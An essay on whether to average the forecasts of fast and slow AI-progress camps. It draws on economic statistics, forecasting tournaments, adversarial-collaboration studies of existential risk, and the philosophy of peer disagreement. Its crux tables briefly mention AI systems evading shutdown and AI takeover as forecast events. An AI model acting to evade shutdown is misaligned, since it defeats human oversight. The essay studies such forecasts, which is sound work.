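|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% forecast for the late 2020s is already a kind of average. Their median forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, which average 2.5% when weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The 2.5% forecast is also higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are around 2%.

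Even in a scenario where machines beat people at most tasks, no group's median came close to 30%. The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity. Karger and colleagues add that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards past values.

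The method of pooling matters here too. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist's 90th percentile is 7.0%. A linear pool of the economists' full distributions has a 90th percentile of 8.4%, because it also reflects how much they disagree.

### What the official statistics show

The American economy grew at an average annual rate of no more than about 2.5% over the four quarters to September 2026, which is what the economists forecast overall. Growth rose from 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The third-quarter rate is above the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, but quarterly growth varies a lot, and it was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

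AI did contribute to the strong quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the government's upward revision partly to spending on the AI buildout. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written before that revision, notes that much of the AI investment went on imported goods, so it added less on net. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive.

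Productivity figures come closer to measuring usefulness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), then revised the figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had forecast annual growth for the late 2020s of 2.0% under slow AI progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.2% under rapid progress.

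The average of the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts matches the recent rise in productivity growth, but this is probably luck. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points and Goldman Sachs's of 1.5 average about 0.8. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is 0.8 points faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. However, the period starts three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. The two estimates also concern different measures of productivity.

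If AI assisted 5.7% of work hours at the end of 2025 and made those hours 25% more productive, it had raised output per hour by about 1.4%, or just under half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT came out. The 25% is only a guess. That annual gain is several times Acemoglu's figure and about a third of Goldman Sachs's, but too small to distinguish from normal variation in the statistics.

The labour market shows no mass displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, who do the office work that AI does best, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast 5% for 2030, or 6% under rapid progress.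 Unemployment is currently below all of these forecasts and closer to the economists', though Amodei's deadline is still years away.

The fall in unemployment makes the job market look stronger than it is. The number of people employed hardly changed over the year, at about 163.6 million, and unemployment fell because a smaller share of people were working or looking for work. This share, the participation rate, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. The economists expected it to reach 61.0% by the start of 2030, so much of the expected decline has already happened. AI is an unlikely cause, since nearly all of the drop in participation came by January and the rate has been almost flat since.

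Effects on particular groups may be easier to see. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but the decline was unrelated to whether the employer had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it.

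AI revenue can beat every forecast without moving these totals because it started so small. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. But two more years of growth at the 2025 rate would take AI revenue to about $2.3 trillion, or more than 7% of American GDP. Either growth will slow sharply or AI will become a large enough part of the economy for its effects to show up in the totals.

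Patel's view amounts to a rule for picking a camp, so standard (c) applies. So far, following the rule would have led to good picks on jobs, growth and public concern, but bad ones on revenue and AI use at work.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two forecasters may disagree about growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to affect growth differently. Seeing how AI progresses will eventually settle only the first kind of disagreement. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much of each kind there was by dividing up the variance in the economists' forecasts.

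For growth in the late 2020s, each economist's own uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance. Disagreement about what growth would be within a given scenario accounts for another 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement between economists concerns AI's economic effects. For the participation rate in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2%.

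These figures somewhat understate disagreement about AI. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of those two to expect are counted as disagreeing about the economy. Judging by the spread of their answers, this could explain roughly 2 of the 16.1 points, too little to change the conclusion. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of AI under the same scenario.

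The economist Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The two findings may describe different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views in the AI industry, and those are the views that make arguments about speed so heated.

A small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute fits the findings of Karger and colleagues. In it, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so most of the gap disappeared.

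The gap over social effects remained. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups remained far apart even when told to assume that progress was three or ten times as fast. With only 18 people, these estimates are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

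Averaging the fast and slow camps' AGI dates therefore gives a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, but not of what would follow. People who expect the same date can disagree about the consequences as much as people who expect different dates.

### Forecasts of harm

Most forecasts of harm can't be checked yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey of LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, close to the superforecasters' 70% and far above the public's 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that date for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

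The same experts think a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far less likely, at 1% by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The median expert attributes about 30% of this century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI under slow progress and about two-thirds under rapid progress.

Cybercrime forecasts can be tested sooner. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Those forecasts rise to $46 billion and $70 billion by 2031.

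Another of the survey's questions shows how much can depend on wording. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

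The AI Digest survey does have some answers. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in four areas by the end of 2025:

| Area | Median forecast of a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

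The median forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.26 on the three questions that have been resolved, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on each. These respondents were more concerned than most people, so averaging their forecasts with calmer ones would have increased the error.

The largest miss was on biological and similar threats. OpenAI's higher rating required a model that could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Many respondents doubted that models would do either by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks they were right about new threats but wrong about help for beginners. It also mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help.

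A later experiment gives the doubters some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The two results can both be right. OpenAI's rating is a company's judgement of what its model could enable, while the trial measured what beginners achieved in hands-on work. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which predate GPT-5.2, the model that Epoch AI thinks met OpenAI's threshold. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. For now, biology fits Patel's view better than revenue does, because AI's measured ability exceeded forecasts but its practical help to novices hasn't yet been demonstrated.

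### What the two sides agreed on in 2025

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. That November, they wrote an article for Asterisk Magazine with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what both sides believed.

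Several of the article's eleven points are recommendations that no outcome can test, such as more transparency from AI companies, more expertise in government and keeping AI from controlling critical systems. Both sides also agree that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that a secret, rapid jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

The forecasts depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until it arrives, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology that spreads gradually. If it arrived within a decade, both agree its effects wouldn't be normal at all. The table compares the main forecasts with the evidence so far.

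| Joint forecast, November 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI spreads gradually until strong AGI | Holding for adoption by firms, but revenue has grown much faster than forecast |
| AI matches or beats experts on most existing tests within a few years | On course: the top FrontierMath score went from 40% to 94% in nine months |
| People still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
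| AI can't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Already wrong in mathematics |
| AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Open |
| Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive before 2029 | Open |

The forecast about science failed within a year. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, as Todd describes. Mathematics may be a special case because it needs no laboratory, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for real-world feedback to slow AI down. But neither side made an exception for mathematics. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it might have seemed, because both sides shared a bias that averaging their views could not remove.

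The three *AI 2027* authors "only barely" accepted the forecast about strong AGI, because their median dates at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Lifland and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier, so they might not accept it today.

The two sides agree on too little after 2029 to provide much basis for a middle position. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and think high test scores are weak evidence of the ability to do a job. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and real work, but puts it much smaller and expects it to close once AI automates AI research. A forecast halfway between them would need a reason for AI to speed up its own development and then stall, and neither side has proposed one.

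## Does a better recent record show which camp to trust on the distant future?

A better recent record is a good reason to trust a camp on similar questions, but a weak reason to trust it on the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has had almost no relation to their views on that risk. This section uses standard (c), which compares the average with what a reader would have chosen in advance, but here the reader can choose either a single camp or unequal weights for the two camps.

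### How much weight a better record earns

If neither forecaster is biased and their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their expected squared errors, as Bednarik and Schultze show. With typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the first forecaster's weight should be:

*w* = *σ*₂² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

If the better forecaster's expected squared error is 1 and the other's is 3, the better one should get 75% of the weight. The weighted forecast then has an expected squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for either the plain average or the better forecaster alone.

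Nobody knows the forecasters' true errors, so a reader may choose the wrong weights. The expected squared error of the weighted average rises equally on either side of the ideal weight, so unequal weights beat equal ones only if the reader's weight is closer to the ideal than 50% is. If one forecaster's expected squared error is 1.5 times the other's, the ideal weight on the better one is 60%. Any weight between 50% and 70% then beats the plain average, but 80% does worse.

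Once the ratio reaches three, a reader who knows which forecaster is better can give that forecaster any weight above 50% and do at least as well as the plain average. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that plain averaging is the better choice only when the difference in ability is small or hard to detect. In one of their examples, one person's error is 50% larger than the other's, and weighting still wins if the reader misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction. They explain that unequal weights do worse in large panels because a panel requires many weights, each with its own error, while two forecasters require only one.

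A reader can also give the larger weight to the wrong camp. Her weights are then twice as far from the ideal as equal weights would be, and the extra squared error grows with the square of that distance. Compared with the plain average, she loses three times as much by picking the wrong camp as she gains by picking the right one. She therefore needs to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the plain average, however large or correlated the errors are. If she is less sure, she should tilt less. At 60% confidence, the best weight is a fifth of the way from 50% to the ideal, or 55% when the ideal is 75%.

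When two camps' errors are correlated, small differences in accuracy can greatly change the ideal weight for each camp's forecast. Suppose one camp's typical error is 10% larger than the other's. The better camp's ideal weight is 55% if their errors are independent, but 81% if the errors have a correlation of 0.85. If the typical error is 20% larger, the ideal weight at that correlation is 105%, which puts the combined forecast beyond the better camp's, on the side away from the other camp's. The fast and slow camps' errors are probably correlated, so finding the right weights would require very precise measurements of their accuracy.

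One compromise is to average a few people with good records. Mannes and colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 economic forecasts. Groups of three to six people, chosen for past accuracy, consistently beat the single best past performer and did at least as well as the whole panel. The researchers suggest that people can usually identify the better members of a group but not the best one. A reader could likewise average several people with good records from both AI camps. However, the economists had records on the same indicators they were forecasting, six months ahead, while nobody has a record on AI catastrophe.

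### What the four AI surprises are worth

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave all four surprising AI results a higher probability than superforecasters did. The experts' probability was about 2.3 times as high for the MATH score, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the olympiad gold medal. Under Bayes' rule, each ratio multiplies the odds that the experts understand AI progress better. If the results were independent, a reader who started at even odds would end up favouring the experts by about 65 to 1.

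But the four results overlap, and if they amount to a single surprise, the odds are only about between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the correlation is 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated forecasters counts the four questions as 1.6 independent ones, which makes the odds about 5 to 1.

Even the 65 to 1 figure concerns only benchmarks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same tournament, the median AI expert gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%. The table shows the linear pool of those two forecasts for a reader who began with equal weights. The last column applies if there is only a one-in-five chance that the group that understands benchmarks better also understands catastrophe better, and if the benchmark record is otherwise irrelevant.

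| Reading of the four results | Odds for the experts | Pooled risk if the record carries over fully | Pooled risk if it has a one-in-five chance of carrying over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 1 to 1 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| One surprise | 3 to 1 | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Partly independent | 5 to 1 | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Four independent results | 65 to 1 | 11.9% | 8.0% |

The one-in-five figure is invented, but it shows that whether a good recent record predicts accuracy about the distant future matters more than how one counts the surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if that group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

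The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, which weakens the case for the experts. Even if only the AI questions are relevant to AI, the institute picked these four because progress had been surprisingly fast, which favours whichever group expected more progress.

Forecasters' recent record is more relevant to when AGI will arrive than to how dangerous it will be, because someone who keeps underestimating progress on benchmarks may also predict too late a date for AGI. But even on timing, the record doesn't clearly favour one camp, since people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late nearly tied in the AI Digest survey.

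### Accuracy and views on risk

The XPT is a more direct test because the same people answered short-range questions and estimated risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared the groups' views on long-term risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

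This is evidence against any claim that the better forecasters clearly favor one camp. Accuracy and views on risk could still be related, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and luck in the accuracy scores shrinks any correlation. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of about that size.

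Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

More short-range questions may not help much, because the two sides often make the same near-term forecasts, and the outcome of a shared forecast can't favour either side. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quotes the tournament's finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators.

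### Two months of structured argument

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two sides still disagreed because they hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The study had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to extinction risks.

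Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups debated on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both could describe the other side's best arguments much as that side would have.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

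| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
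| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Views moved very little, and some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of the public and political response to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to discuss regulation. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap.

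The XPT had given a similar result. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, changed both sides' views little (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). This stubbornness also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

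The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

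No single test could be expected to change the sceptics' forecasts much more. A consistent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction, so her present forecast must equal the average of her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore believe there is at most a 10% chance that she will later say 1% or more.

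The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put most of that risk after 2100. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to become the dominant force in the world.

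Much of the dispute is about timing, but the sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be hard and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. Records on short-range forecasts give little evidence about which starting point is better.

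### Why faster progress may not close the gap

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but participants said at the time that many such advances would hardly change their minds. The table shows each group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 if an event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't. (The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from participants' other answers, and each figure is a separate median.)

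| Event by 2030 | Concerned group, if it happens | Concerned group, if not | Sceptical group, if it happens | Sceptical group, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
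| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has since done so, which the participants say leaves a gap of about 20 percentage points.

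Each side's most informative crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence. But the sceptics would not have changed their forecast at all if the safety researchers had become less worried.

The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of danger, but their forecasts would still have been far from the other side's. Two events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030 would have raised the median sceptic's forecast to only 1.3%.

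People may misjudge what would change their minds, though, and nobody asked these participants how they would react to several surprises at once. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose them for their strong disagreement, so less committed forecasters may respond more. The LEAP experts' forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress suggest they might.

### Other reasons to favour a camp

The XPT also measured how well participants predicted one another's answers, as a possible early sign of reliability on questions that won't resolve for decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This slightly favours the sceptical camp. But the institute is still testing whether the skill correlates with long-range accuracy, and people with common opinions have an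 advantage because they can assume that others think as they do.

The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, and their knowledge of the subject is a reason to trust them instead. But it is hard to tell how much of their worry comes from that knowledge and how much from the kind of people who become experts and take part in a tournament. Some people study AI risk because they already think it is high, and about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out of the tournament more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). One commenter suggests that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

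Superforecasters, too, were selected, in their case for accuracy over short periods, when expecting little change often works. That habit could help a forecaster in most years but fail badly if AI changes the world abruptly.

A person's general outlook may shape their forecast of AI risk as much as anything they know about AI. XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Sceptics aren't the only ones with good forecasting records. Another commenter points out that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety have strong records and give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but concedes that this is a very small sample.

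Estimates of very low probabilities may also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a public survey connected with the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. Still, the effect is a reason not to read much into the difference between a sceptic who says 0.1% and one who says 0.001%.

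Together, these signs don't justify moving far from equal weights on the two camps' forecasts of catastrophe. They favour different camps, and no one has checked any of them against long-range outcomes.

### Can AI forecasters settle it?

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. On questions taken from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

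Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters who mostly worked alone and updated their forecasts little. Research shows teams do better. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems largely repeat market prices. In earlier results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

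Newer contests against active human forecasters also show a near-tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the small group of the best bots did much better than the average of all of them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks AI is close to the best humans on social and political questions, having argued a year earlier that it couldn't compete with them.

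If AI forecasters were equally good at long-range questions, they could serve as a third opinion from outside both camps. There are several reasons to doubt that they are. One is that many questions about catastrophe are conditional, such as how risky AI would be if governments slowed its development. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

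The institute is now testing AI forecasters on the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same position, changing one thing each time to see its effect, which is impossible in the real world. The method could therefore show whether AI systems understand cause and effect, but it can't check their forecasts for 2100.

AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as people do. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have done so every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. Adding AI forecasters' predictions to an average of the fast and slow camps would probably make the average slower rather than correct the bias that many human forecasters share.

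Testing AI systems on old long-range questions is difficult because their training data may include the answers. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested one on interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024, with controls to keep out later information, and it matched the market. A fair test of a 25-year forecast would need a system trained on nothing written in the last 25 years, but today's systems were trained on a great deal of text from that period.

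## What should a person do when the camps stay far apart?

A reader with no good reason to favour either camp should usually divide her belief between them, but she shouldn't plan for the date halfway between their forecasts. Standard (c), which compares the average with the camp she would have picked, applies to her beliefs. To choose a plan, she should compare the downsides of the different options.

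### Giving a rival's view equal weight

Two people are "epistemic peers" on a question if, when they disagree about it, each is as likely as the other to be right. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which a person who disagrees with a peer should not think herself more likely than the peer to be right.

In Elga's main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never hear the results. If one friend is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right in about 70, and would be almost certain that she is the better judge. But she has learned nothing about who judges better, so Elga concludes that her 70% was unreasonable. A member of the concerned camp reasons in the same way if they treat every disagreement with a sceptic as another mistake by the sceptic.

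Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that people have limited evidence and don't always respond to it well. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get different answers. He argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer.

How much weight a person should give someone else's view depends on how likely she would have thought that person was to be right before she worked through the question herself. In another version of the restaurant example, one friend calculates a share of $28 for a modest dinner and the other calculates $280. Elga thinks the first friend can favour her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that an absurd-looking answer is probably wrong.

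The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial. Elga replies that opponents on such questions seldom count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Elga thinks that if Ann also set aside her views on all the related questions, she would have too little left to form any opinion of Beth's reliability.

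The AI camps are more like Ann and Beth than like friends splitting a bill. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) compares people who expect AGI to transform society with people who doubt it, and traces much of their disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead to look, and what path technology follows in the long run. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

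On Elga's view, then, committed members of both camps can keep much of their confidence, even those in the camp that is wrong, although he thinks people should defer to others far more than they do. A reader outside both camps doesn't have this exemption. If she would have thought the camps equally likely to be right, she should weight their forecasts equally, so forecasts of 20% and 0.12% average to about 10%.

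### Does the evidence still count?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view ignores the evidence itself. Suppose two people with the same evidence give a hypothesis 80% and 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it. Kelly accepts that the person who read it correctly may have to move a little, but not that far.

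In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. If they average their estimates, they get 80%, which is now the reasonable belief for both on the equal weight view.

This is another case of shared bias. In the 2022 tournament, no weighted average of the superforecasters' and domain experts' forecasts could have given AI more than an 8.6% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal. Evidence about how fast language models were improving could have supported a higher estimate. But Kelly's advice is hard to follow, because members of both camps believe they have read the evidence correctly and can take the advice as permission to keep their current views.

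Kelly and Elga agree that someone who knows only her peers' opinions should weight them equally, so both would have a newcomer who has seen only the two forecasts say about 10%. Kelly gives someone who has spent months on the arguments more freedom to move towards the camp with the better case, but he allows that enough independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence.

### Deferring to the crowd

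Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further and argues that on almost any question, a person should give her own opinion no more weight than that of one other equally good judge, and should adopt whatever an idealised consensus of experts would believe. If the experts are divided, in his view, she should have little confidence in any answer.

Suppose Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge, gives 40%. An outsider forecasting many such trees would do best to average the two and say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because their numbers already reflect their reasons. He also asks people who reject expert opinion because they have spotted a bias in it why their own judgment would be better. A political bias that affects professional economists probably affects amateurs too, and the professionals still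 know more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this kind of modesty ignores evidence. Dreamers usually think they are awake, but a person who is awake shouldn't conclude that she has a one-in-three chance of being asleep. Similarly, someone who has studied a subject, or has checked which experts tend to be right, should use what she knows, even though cranks say similar things about themselves. He advises spending most of one's time on the question itself and less on who deserves trust. But he also warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that people who look for signs that a field is broken will find them whether or not it is.

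Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about how often outsiders beat the experts. In a comment on his essay, Lewis credits the community around Yudkowsky with one big win, AI, and little else. That supports deferring to experts in general but weakens the case for deferring to them on AI. Since 2022, a reader who deferred to the median expert would have underestimated AI's progress on most tests but forecast jobs and economic growth well.

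Deference can also make the crowd less accurate. Suppose Charlie, like Beatrice, would give the oak 40% on his own. The three people's own opinions average 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, the stated figures average 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. Lewis suggests that people publish their own impression and keep the averaged belief for private use. AI forecasters read each other's work, so an average of their published dates may count the most influential forecasters several times.

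Another problem is that a modest person should apparently give up modesty, since Lewis concedes that only a minority of the relevant experts accept views like his. Lewis makes an exception for modesty, but Christensen (2026) argues in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that no exception is necessary, because a person can rationally go on believing modestly while doubting that it is rational to do so.

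### When the middle is a fallacy

Splitting the difference is a fallacy when someone concludes that the truth is probably near the middle merely because there is a camp on either side. If one friend's answer is $28 and the other's is $280, the average is $154, which is almost certainly wrong. A reader who has no idea which friend made the mistake can give each answer a 50% chance of being right without believing that the correct answer is $154.

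The middle is sometimes a good guess. Kelly describes two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. If their errors are small and random, 70 is a sensible estimate.

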